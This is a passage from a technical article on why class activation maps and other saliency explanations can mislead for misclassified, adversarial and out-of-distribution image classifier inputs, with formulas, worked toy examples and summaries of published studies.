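# Limits of class activation maps and saliency explanations for misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

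## Heatmaps and the kinds of wrong prediction

A class activation map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts of it led an image classifier to its answer. Such a map is most useful when the answer looks wrong. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat too slightly for anyone to notice, and a standard network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Suppose the heatmap for "airliner" shows a red patch over the dog's head, although nothing in the picture is shaped like an aircraft. The altered pixels around the head may have pushed the network towards "airliner", or the patch might have appeared there whatever the network had answered. The heatmap looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the software produces the map and what kind of mistake the map has to explain.

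### How class scores become a heatmap

Class activation maps come from convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere. The patterns in early layers are edges and patches of colour; in the last convolutional layer they can correspond to parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel. The last layer's feature maps are coarse. In VGG-16, the network in the airliner case, they measure 14 by 14 cells, so a heatmap built from them has 196 values for the whole photograph.

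In the simplest design the network then reduces each feature map to its average, a step known as global average pooling. The average records how strongly a pattern occurs in the image as a whole and discards where it occurs. For each class the network multiplies these averages by a set of learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is the class score, or logit. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes:

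P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and j runs over every class. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so a classifier with no class for "none of these" must divide all the probability among the classes it has. VGG-16 has 1,000 classes, taken from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most studies of classifier errors. A probability of 0.9999 for "airliner" means that the exponential of the airliner score is 9,999 times the sum of the exponentials of the other 999 scores. The probability compares the airliner score with the other scores and does not measure how much the picture resembles an aircraft.

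Pooling throws the locations away, but Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that one can weight the feature maps first and leave the averaging out. The result is the class activation map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c A_k(x, y)

- c is the explained class, the one for which somebody wants a heatmap.
- (x, y) is one cell of the grid.
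- A_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k in that cell.
- w_k^c is the learned weight that connects feature map k to class c.

Suppose one feature map responds to floppy ears and has the value 5 in the cell over the dog's ear. If its weight is 0.8 for "boxer" and 0.1 for "airliner", it adds 4 to the boxer map and 0.5 to the airliner map in that cell. Software sums these contributions over all the feature maps, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it. The average of M_c over all cells equals the class score, apart from a constant. Since each class has its own weights, an ImageNet network has 1,000 class activation maps for one photograph, and the formula works the same way for "airliner" as for "boxer".

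Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network trained only on class labels could also locate objects. On a standard localisation test, all five of the best network's guesses failed 37.1% of the time, against 34.2% for an older network trained on hand-drawn boxes. The result did much to recommend the method, but the test counts a guess as correct only when its class and box both match something in the image, so it does not evaluate the map of a class that the image does not contain.

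The formula also requires a network that ends in global average pooling and a single layer of weights. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the top layers off several well-known networks and retrain them, in most cases at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM removes this requirement. Instead of reading the weights off the last layer, it estimates them from gradients, that is, from how much the class score would change if the value in one cell of a feature map rose slightly:

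α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_x,y ∂S_c / ∂A_k(x, y)

L_c(x, y) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A_k(x, y) )

Z is the number of cells in the grid, so α_k^c is the average gradient for feature map k, and it replaces w_k^c. L_c is the finished heatmap. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. In a network that already has global average pooling, α_k^c and w_k^c differ only by a constant factor, so Grad-CAM gives the ordinary class activation map without its negative values.

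Dropping the negative values makes the map of a wrong prediction harder to interpret, because regions that counted against the class come out blank, just like regions that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative regions probably belong to other classes in the image, and they found that maps made without this step sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. Gradients also describe how the score responds to a small change around this particular image, which may not equal what a region contributed to the score.

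Grad-CAM needs no retraining, so anyone with access to a trained network can run it. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, call class activation mapping one of the most widely used families of visual explanation. They cover 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods, including versions for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They leave out papers that merely apply the maps, so their review doesn't measure how often the maps are used. Some reviews of medical research do. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, the family appears in 21 of 32 studies. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM alone accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies,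 of which 47 explained their models in some way and 31 used Grad-CAM. These figures come from research papers in three areas of medicine, so they are a poor guide to what hospitals or companies use.

Other methods compute heatmaps over the image itself rather than from feature maps. A gradient map gives each pixel the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. An occlusion map records how far the class score falls when each patch of the image is covered in turn. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often plain grey, to the input image. The resulting pixel values sum to the difference between the two images' class scores, so the map depends on which reference is used.

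These methods can disagree badly about the same prediction. In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a dog with a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. A plain gradient map and a smoothed one both highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

### What the image offers in support of the error

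Most of what researchers know about the errors of good classifiers comes from sorting them by hand. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer had made on a set of ImageNet photographs. They judged the model right, the matter unclear or the original label wrong in 298 cases, and sorted the other 378 by type. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that does similar sorting and ran it on 962 models. The useful way to divide such errors when reading a heatmap is by the visible evidence for the predicted class, meaning features that a person would accept as a reason for it.

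In most errors, the predicted class looks like the object in the picture. The panel attributed 64.0% of the 378 errors to confusion between two similar classes. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a French horn that a model classified as a cornet. In another 14.3%, the object belonged to no ImageNet class and the model chose a similar one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. In a further 7.9%, the object was an atypical example of its true class and resembled the predicted class. A person can see the likeness in all of these cases. A heatmap that highlights the horn's tubing helps explain the cornet prediction, but the same tubing would support "French horn" about as well.

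Sometimes the model names something that is in the picture but is not what the label refers to. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one valid label. One photograph labeled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, but "barn" counts as an error under the original labels. Peychev and colleagues found that such missing labels explain up to 60% of a model's errors when the scoring allows only one right answer. A heatmap can quickly settle these cases by showing whether the red patch covers the barn. Newer models still make these errors. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) examines images on which one of two recent models failed and the other succeeded, and sorts the failures into similar classes and pictures with several objects. It illustrates both groups with selected images but does not report how many failures fall into each.

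Misleading context is a less certain category. In these errors, the predicted object is absent but the things that usually surround it are present, as when a ski mask and a view of the Alps lead a model to answer "ski" for an image with no skis. The panel assigned 13.8% of the errors to this type. For one image wrongly labelled "dishwasher", Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training images that the model represented most similarly, and eight showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which the main object was painted out of ImageNet photographs. For some classes, including snorkel, bobsled and volleyball, models still predicted the object's label.

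Most errors are not tested this way. The program of Peychev and colleagues classifies an error as contextual if the predicted class often appears in labelled photographs together with a class that is really present. This does not show what the model relied on. Of the 52 errors that the human panel had attributed to context, the program classified 7 as contextual and left 23 unexplained. "Misleading context" is therefore often a guess about the model, and people use a heatmap hoping to confirm it.

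The remaining predictions are those for which the image holds no visible evidence, such as the airliner. The best-studied examples are adversarial images. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make the model err; the original is called the clean image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the wrong answers come with high confidence. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), x is the clean image, x̃ is the adversarial one, and the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small. The attacker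 chooses the alteration, out of all the tiny ones possible, for its effect on the output.

A classifier can give an answer without visible evidence even when nobody has attacked it. It assigns a class even to an image of pure random noise, because the softmax probabilities must add up to 1. The same happens with an out-of-distribution input, one from a different source or of a different kind than the training data, such as a chest X-ray given to a network trained on animals and household objects. Some unfamiliar inputs do contain visible evidence for the predicted class. The chinchilla, for example, was outside the list of classes but looked like a hamster. When Vasudevan and colleagues tested their model on ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of test photographs, the 53 errors they reviewed fell into much the same types as before. ImageNetV2 is only a mild change of source, so we can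 infer little from this result about inputs such as X-rays.

It is hard to say how often models misclassify ordinary photographs for no visible reason. The panel assigned a category to all 378 errors, but its definition of a contextual error included extreme cases with no clear sign of the predicted object. The program left 62 of the same errors unexplained. Some of the difference must come from how hard people look for a resemblance once they know the model's answer, and a reason they find in the picture may not be what caused the error.

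The airliner prediction is harder to explain than the others because the photograph contains nothing the viewer can compare the heatmap with. A map for "barn" that covers the barn fits the prediction, and one that covers empty sky gives the viewer reason to doubt either the map or the model. For "airliner", no region would be the right one. The appearance of the dog's head doesn't support the red patch there, but it doesn't refute it either, because something in the pixel values did cause the network to predict "airliner". The viewer may therefore be unable to tell whether the map accurately shows a strange cause or is arbitrary.

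### Faithfulness and plausibility

The barn and the airliner require two different standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. Someone who checks a heatmap by eye is judging its plausibility and hoping that it is also faithful.

An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues illustrates how a heatmap can be implausible but still faithful to the network. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, where it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which were implausible because a hairstyle is not a sensible reason to call somebody a nurse.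 The maps were probably faithful, though, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, a retrained network reached 90%. A map highlighting a stethoscope would have looked more plausible, but it would have hidden the first network's gender bias.

The opposite failure is more dangerous because the map looks right. Eshghi and colleagues note that a map can cover the object neatly and still be unfaithful if the model relied on the background. Direct evidence that these maps are faithful was weak from the start. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps and the original class activation maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. They used a rank correlation, in which 1 means that two maps order the regions identically and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.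 Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and the original class activation map 0.208. Both scores are far from 1, and occlusion is itself only one way to estimate what a network used. The map for the airliner prediction cannot even be checked by eye, because no part of a dog or a cat is a sensible reason for that answer. Only evidence that the map is faithful could justify believing it.

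## Why a class activation map almost always highlights something

In many networks, any class with a high enough score must have a positive region somewhere in its map, whatever the picture contains. This follows from the algebra that relates the map to the score. The red patch over the dog's head may therefore reveal little about why the network predicted "airliner". The software that colours the map also hides how strong the region is. In other networks, Grad-CAM can colour regions that had no effect on the prediction.

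### The map adds up to the class score

The full formula for the class score in a network with global average pooling also includes a bias, b_c, a constant that the network learns for each class and adds for every image alike:

S_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_x,y A_k(x, y)

The order of addition makes no difference to a sum, so we can add over the feature maps first and over the cells afterwards:

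S_c = b_c + (1/Z) Σ_x,y [ Σ_k w_k^c A_k(x, y) ] = b_c + (1/Z) Σ_x,y M_c(x, y)

The expression in square brackets is the class activation map, so the class score equals the bias plus the mean of the map. Zhou and colleagues derived the map this way after setting the bias to zero, because it had little or no effect on accuracy. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) pointed out that removing the bias is unnecessary. The bias does not depend on the feature maps, so its gradient is zero and it never enters the heatmap.

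Suppose the class "airliner" has a bias of 0 and a score of 12, and the last grid measures 7 by 7. The 49 cells of the airliner map must then add up to 12 × 49 = 588. Every photograph with this score gives the same total, and only the distribution across the cells varies.

A heatmap for the predicted class therefore cannot confirm the prediction. A strongly positive map for "airliner" repeats what the high "airliner" score already showed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call the map a rearrangement of the evidence in the score rather than an independent measurement. The map does add the location of that evidence. The score would be the same whether one cell held all 588 or each of the 49 cells held 12.

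The same equation explains why a blank map is rare. If a class scores above its bias, the mean of its map is positive, so at least one cell must be positive. ReLU does not change that cell, and the colour scale shows the highest cell in red. The predicted class has the highest score, so it usually scores above its bias, whether the picture really shows an aircraft or an attacker has pushed the score up.

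A class activation map can be blank when all the scores are low. Softmax only compares scores, so a network can predict "airliner" with a score of −2 if every other class scores lower. With a bias of 0, the mean of the airliner map is then −2. The map may still contain a positive cell, as it would with the values 4, −4, −4 and −4, but if every cell is negative, ReLU sets them all to zero. An image that activates none of the last layer's filters also produces a blank map. Each class's score then equals its bias, and the network picks the class with the largest bias. In both cases, a blank map means that no region counted in favour of the predicted class.

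All this holds exactly for networks that end in global average pooling and one layer of weights. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among them. VGG-16, the network in the airliner case, passes its feature maps through three more layers, so its scores need not equal the mean of any Grad-CAM map, and the algebra does not guarantee that a map has a positive cell. Its maps have a different weakness, caused by how Grad-CAM averages gradients.

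### Four different maps, one picture

Users almost never see a map's raw values, because the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1 before applying the colours. This rescaling can erase the difference between the map for a right answer and the map for a wrong one.

A toy network has two feature maps, each a 2 by 2 grid. The class "dog" gives them the weights 1 and 0, "airliner" gives them 0 and 1, and both biases are 0. For the clean image, the top-left cell is 4 in the first feature map and 0.5 in the second, and all other cells are 0. The dog score is the average of 4, 0, 0 and 0, which is 1, and the airliner score is 0.125. An attacker then alters the image so that the top-left values become 1 and 6, which changes the scores to 0.25 for "dog" and 1.5 for "airliner". If these are the only classes, the prediction changes from 71% "dog" to 78% "airliner".

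| Image | Explained class | Class score | Top-left cell of the map | Top-left cell after division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Clean | airliner | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attacked | dog | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | airliner | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |

Each map has a single non-zero cell, and dividing by the maximum turns that cell into 1. The four heatmaps are therefore identical, with a red top-left corner and nothing else, even though the attack reversed the prediction. The airliner evidence in the clean image was too weak to determine the prediction, but it looks as strong as the evidence that did so after the attack.

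Putting the maps on a common scale would restore the difference. Dividing all four by 6, the largest value among them, gives peaks of about 0.67 and 0.08 for the clean image and 0.17 and 1 for the attacked one. Printing the class score and the highest raw value beside each heatmap would also show the difference.

The example is deliberately extreme because all the activity sits in one cell. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and the class activation maps for different classes can highlight different regions. In a photograph of a dome, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and their map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. The toy network proves only that the scaled maps can be the same when the predictions differ. When the altered pixels and the dog excite the same part of the grid, we should not expect to tell them apart by the colours.

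Another kind of rescaling can create a hot spot out of almost nothing. Suppose the airliner map has the values 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. Its mean, and so the airliner score, is 1.525. The fourth cell supplies 26% of the total and each of the others just under 25%, so the evidence has practically no location. Division by the maximum would show this, with three cells at 0.94 and one at 1. Min-max scaling, however, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest:

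scaled value = (value − 1.5) / (1.6 − 1.5)

The result is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The user sees one red cell in a blue field and may conclude that the network found an airliner in that corner. The two kinds of scaling agree whenever the lowest value is zero, as it often is after ReLU. They differ when every cell is positive, which might well happen with a picture of uniform texture or noise. The heatmap would then look precise even though the class has no particular place in the image.

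### From grid cells to pixels

The software must also enlarge a small grid to cover the whole photograph. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, and each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32. A cell of that size can contain a dog's eye and part of the wall behind it. Zhou and colleagues believed that GoogLeNet's 7 by 7 grid limited how well the network could locate objects. After they removed some of its layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, the share of images on which all five guesses failed the localisation test dropped from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the altered network classified images slightly less accurately.

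Enlarging the grid adds no information. Grad-CAM normally uses bilinear interpolation, which blends gradually from the value at one cell centre to the value at the next. A single cell with a high value becomes a blurred spot about two cells wide, or 64 pixels on a 7 by 7 grid, which is roughly the size of an animal's head in many photographs. The interpolation produces the rounded outline, which would look the same over a head or a patch of noise.

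The colours are also misleading because a cell depends on more than the pixels beneath it. Each layer's filters work on the output of the layer below, so the region of the image that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, grows with every layer. In VGG-16, thirteen layers of 3 by 3 filters and the four pooling steps between them give a cell in the last grid a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels. That is about three quarters of the photograph and 150 times the area of the square that the heatmap colours. Pixels near the middle of the field are likely to matter more because they reach the cell by more routes, but pixels at the edge can still contribute.

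This matters a great deal for an adversarial image, in which the attacker may alter pixels anywhere. A red cell over the dog's head shows that the feature maps were active there, but the pixels that activated them may lie on the dog's back, on the cat or in the background. Even an exact calculation at the grid level would not identify the pixels that changed the prediction from dog to airliner.

### Regions the network did not use

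Grad-CAM has an additional problem in networks without global average pooling. It averages the gradients for each feature map into a single weight and applies that weight at every location, but later layers may use the feature map differently at different locations.

Suppose a feature map has the value 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells of a 2 by 2 grid and zero in the other two. A single fully connected layer follows, with a separate weight for each cell. Its weight for "airliner" is 2 in the top-left cell, −1 in the bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere. The top-left cell adds 8 to the airliner score and the bottom-right cell subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. Both cells then have the value 1, so the heatmap colours them equally red, although the bottom-right cell lowered the airliner score.

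Draelos and Carin identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

H_c(x, y) = Σ_k [ ∂S_c / ∂A_k(x, y) ] · A_k(x, y)

In the example, HiResCAM gives 8 and −4, the amounts the two cells contributed. When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradient in each cell equals the layer's weight there. Each value in H_c is then that cell's contribution to the class score, and the values add up to the score minus its bias. Grad-CAM can only multiply all the values in a feature map by the same positive or negative factor.

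To measure how much this matters, Draelos and Carin replaced the pooling in a ResNet and a DenseNet with one fully connected layer and trained both on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the ResNet had used was 0.63 for sofas and 3.03 for airplanes, the lowest and highest values in the comparison. For HiResCAM, the distance was 0 for every class in both networks. This result follows from the proof and isn't independent evidence for HiResCAM, because the researchers defined the locations used by the same calculation that produces the HiResCAM map.

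Users may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made each one. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. They also found its highlights larger and smoother for most classes. In this experiment, averaging made the maps more plausible but less faithful. Averaging can also make maps less plausible. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

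A more direct demonstration requires a network that provably cannot use part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one and tested whether heatmaps stayed blank in that part.

They began with a proof about a very simple network: one layer of filters, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and a layer of weights. All the weights attached to the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the lower half of the image has no effect on the score, apart from a narrow strip at the border. The filters and the remaining weights are random, as they are before training. For a cell at position (i, j), the expected Grad-CAM value then satisfies

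E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

- V is the number of filters.
- h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, and h′ and w′ are the same after pooling.
- τ is the standard deviation of the random weights.
- ‖m‖ is the overall brightness of the image patch beneath the cell, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

With more than 20 filters, the right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the hidden half. The proof relies on the fact that Grad-CAM computes each filter's weight from the upper half, where the network's own weights are not zero, and then applies it to the lower half as well. Because the feature maps are never negative and the random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the weighted sum of the maps in a hidden cell is as likely to be above zero as below it.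 ReLU sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average is positive.

The theorem only covers an average over many untrained networks. In any one of them, a given hidden cell has about an even chance of being blank. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their random starting point during training, and they also trained a realistic network themselves.

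They removed the final pooling step from VGG-16 and set the weights connecting the lower 9 rows of the 14 by 14 grid to the next layer to zero, keeping them there throughout training on ImageNet. The 5 remaining rows had wide receptive fields that covered the top 170 rows of pixels, so only the bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the image, were completely hidden. The network was still a usable classifier: its first guess was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those weights intact.

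Each test image had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part. One set had 100 composites of ImageNet photographs, with the upper 170 rows from one picture and the lower 54 from another. The other set had 100 images that an image generator made from prompts for one animal stacked on another. To score each heatmap, the researchers took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the hidden strip, divided it by the same quantity for the whole map, and multiplied by 100. A map with only zeros in the strip would score 0, and a uniform map would score about 49.

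| Method | How it weights a feature map | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient in every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | The score of the image when the feature map serves as a mask | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | The fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | An average gradient that favours active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
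| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | A search for the weights that maximise the masked image's score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | The main pattern of variation across the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM coloured a part of the image that could not have affected the prediction. Abandoning gradients did not help much. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure how the score responds to real changes, but they too use one weight per feature map and apply it to both the visible and hidden animals. Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM. This may be because it optimises a mask to keep the class score high, and uncovering pixels that the network cannot use does not lower that score.

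The images were a severe test because the hidden animal was bound to activate the same filters as the visible one. Results varied widely from image to image, by 13.4 points either way for Grad-CAM on the composites. An ordinary network has no hidden strip, so these numbers do not estimate how often a normal heatmap is wrong. They do show that Grad-CAM can colour a region red even when it didn't affect the network's output. In the airliner photograph, the activity that decided the classification could lie in one corner of the grid while the heatmap also colours the dog's head because the same filters respond there.

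HiResCAM is the better choice where its guarantee applies, but the guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer of networks in which exactly one fully connected layer follows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network had three fully connected layers, so the proof did not cover it. HiResCAM still scored 0 on that network because the blocked weights made every gradient in the lower rows zero. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that offered both class-specific maps and such a guarantee for every network and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommended choosing a network with the right design from the start.

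In a network with global average pooling, switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM doesn't change the heatmap, because the gradient of a feature map is the same in every cell and averaging it loses no information. HiResCAM would therefore give the same four identical heatmaps in the dog and airliner example.

A heatmap can be exact for the cells of the grid and still be wrong about the pixels. In the blocked network, Grad-CAM coloured too much of the image, but HiResCAM left the lower 61% blank when only 24% was hidden. Pixels in the band between could still change the prediction because they lay in the receptive fields of the cells above them.

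### Masks found by search

Optimised-mask methods, which search for the pixels that matter instead of using feature maps, can create the evidence they are supposed to find. They adjust a mask over the image until the visible part alone produces the chosen class. They seem to avoid the problems of class activation maps because they work on pixels and check the result by running the network, but a search that can alter many pixels freely is very similar to an adversarial attack.

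Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with an image that was entirely black. Their method begins with a plain grey picture and lets parts of the input image show through:

e = m · x

Here x is the input image, e is the explanation and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour channel. The network receives pixel values measured relative to the average colour of its training data, so zero means grey. The explanation is therefore grey where the mask is 0 and shows the original pixel where the mask is 1. If the input is black, the search can set each colour channel of each pixel to any value from grey to black, which is enough to draw a faint pattern.

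Wagner and colleagues tried to explain 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with this black image, leaving out the classes that the network predicted for the black image and for the grey starting picture. Without a defence, the search succeeded for all 998 classes in each of four networks. For example, it found an "explanation" for iguana in the black image. They also ran the search on 1,000 ordinary photographs, choosing for each the class that the network considered least likely, and it again succeeded every time. In one case it turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into an image that the network classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1.

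The red patch in a class activation map has a different cause. The map redistributes a score that the network gave the image, whereas an undefended search raises the score of whichever class the user asks about. Both methods produce an explanation whether or not the image supports the class, so a user who sees only the finished mask may be misled in the same way.

Earlier mask methods restricted the search with coarse masks, penalties on sharp changes or random disturbances, all of which make an adversarial pattern harder to draw. Wagner and colleagues objected that these defences generally depend on hand-tuned settings and blur the explanation. A blurred mask cannot show a wire fence or a tiny lesion in the eye.

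Their own defence limits what the explanation may activate inside the network. The software first runs the original image and records the output of every neuron, meaning every cell of every feature map and every unit in the later layers except the final classification layer. During the search, each neuron's output should stay between zero and its recorded value. A neuron that output 3 for the original image may take any value from 0 to 3, and one that output 0 should stay at 0. The software enforces this by blocking the gradient through any neuron that has left its permitted range, so the gradient does not push it further out. The network stays unchanged, and the explanation can contain only features that the original image already had in the same place.

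With the defence in place, the search succeeded for at most 0.1% of the classes on the black image. On the photographs, it succeeded in 0.2% of cases for VGG-16 and in none for the other three networks. Those two successes had low confidence, and the researchers assumed that the images contained some real evidence for the class.

The defence requires no tuning or blurring, but it requires access to every layer of the network, which users of a commercial service do not normally have. The search it protects is also slow. Wagner and colleagues ran 500 steps for each explanation and tried up to 13 settings for the mask's sparsity, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

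The defence has a more important limitation when the prediction is wrong. Its tests used classes that the network had not predicted, for which an empty explanation was reasonable. In the airliner example, the network has predicted the class, and the explanation is for the altered photograph. The neurons that the attacker switched on are already active when the software records its limits, so the defence will let the explanation use them. It prevents the search from creating a second attack, but it cannot remove the first, and should not, because the first attack caused the prediction. Even with a good defence, the mask for "airliner" may therefore contain scattered pixels in which nobody can see an aircraft.

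## Choosing which class the heatmap should explain

When a network predicts "airliner" for a photo that a person would label "boxer", anyone investigating the error can make a heatmap for either class and has to decide which to explain. The "airliner" map shows which parts of the image supported the wrong answer, here the dog's head, and the "boxer" map shows which parts, if any, supported the right one. Comparing the maps shows whether the two classes drew on the same part of the image. Subtracting the "boxer" map from the "airliner" map shows which regions favoured the wrong class over the right one.

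The subtraction is a contrastive explanation, which explains why the model predicted one class rather than another specific class. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) groups Grad-CAM with the methods that answer "Why P?", where P is the predicted class, and proposes a contrastive method that leaves the input image unchanged. People who ask why a network predicted "airliner" usually want to know why it didn't predict "dog", and the two questions can have different answers.

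### Errors that a single-class map seems to explain

The map of the predicted class is enough to explain some mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps of both the correct and the predicted class for photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified. They used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map to show details such as stripes. In two of the four errors they show, the correct class was not among the network's top five guesses. Some failures came from ambiguities in ImageNet's labels. They concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations", but did not report how many errors this held for.

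*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) sharpens the last layer's class activation map with finer-grid maps from earlier layers. It weights each feature map by how much hiding or revealing the region where that map is active changes the class probability. The researchers then used the finished map as a mask, leaving only the highlighted part of the photograph visible. In one image that VGG-16 had classified as "strawberry", the visible part looked like a strawberry. In a photograph of a compass that the network had classified as a chainsaw, they found typical chainsaw features.

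Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, used a saliency map to explain an error in a much simpler setting, a network with a single hidden layer of 24 units that distinguished handwritten 4s from 9s. For a 4 that the network classified correctly, the map highlighted the vertical stem and the horizontal crossbar. For a 4 that it misclassified as a 9, the crossbar was faint, and the map highlighted the upper stem and the empty space beside it. Kumar calls this a "smoking gun" for the error. This explanation is plausible, but the two maps come from different drawings, so differences in the strokes may account for part of the shift. The network also has only one output, so any change that makes "9" more probable makes "4" less probable by the same amount. Its map therefore necessarily contrasts the two classes, unlike a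 class activation map from a network with 1,000 class scores.

When selecting examples, Englebert and colleagues left out confusions between similar classes, which Vasudevan and colleagues' panel found to be the majority of errors, and images in which the network had named another object that was present. That makes the strawberry and the chainsaw more impressive, since those predictions looked inexplicable at first, but we can't tell from two successes how many such predictions stayed inexplicable. The viewers also knew the network's answer before they looked. Someone who has just read "chainsaw" and sees a compass with most of the picture hidden may find a chainsaw in many different patches. Showing the patch to people who had not seen the label would have been a stronger test.

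In all these cases, unlike that of the airliner, a person could find a resemblance in the picture. But even where a resemblance exists, the map may be too coarse to identify it. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) point out in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* that ordinary maps often look the same for right and wrong predictions. In their example, the map highlights a whole seabird whether the network predicts "Laysan albatross", which is correct, or "frigatebird", which is wrong. A user learns from either map only that the network used the part of the image containing the bird.

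Comparing the maps of both classes helps only if the maps differ visibly. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with 43 online workers, using photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. The workers saw a map for one of the two and were asked which object it depicted. With Guided Grad-CAM they were right 61.23% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The maps should be harder still to tell apart when both classes, such as albatross and frigatebird, depend on the same pixels.

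### When the rival's score falls

A map for the predicted class can miss the cause of an error completely, even if it is exact. The reason is that the prediction depends on more than one score. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, stress that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the airliner score gives

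P_airliner = 1 / (1 + exp(S_dog − S_airliner))

Suppose that a network with global average pooling and no biases gives a photograph a dog score of 10 and an airliner score of 9. The probability of "airliner" is 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27, and the network correctly predicts "dog". If a change to the image lowers the dog score to 5 and leaves the airliner score at 9, the probability of "airliner" rises to 0.98.

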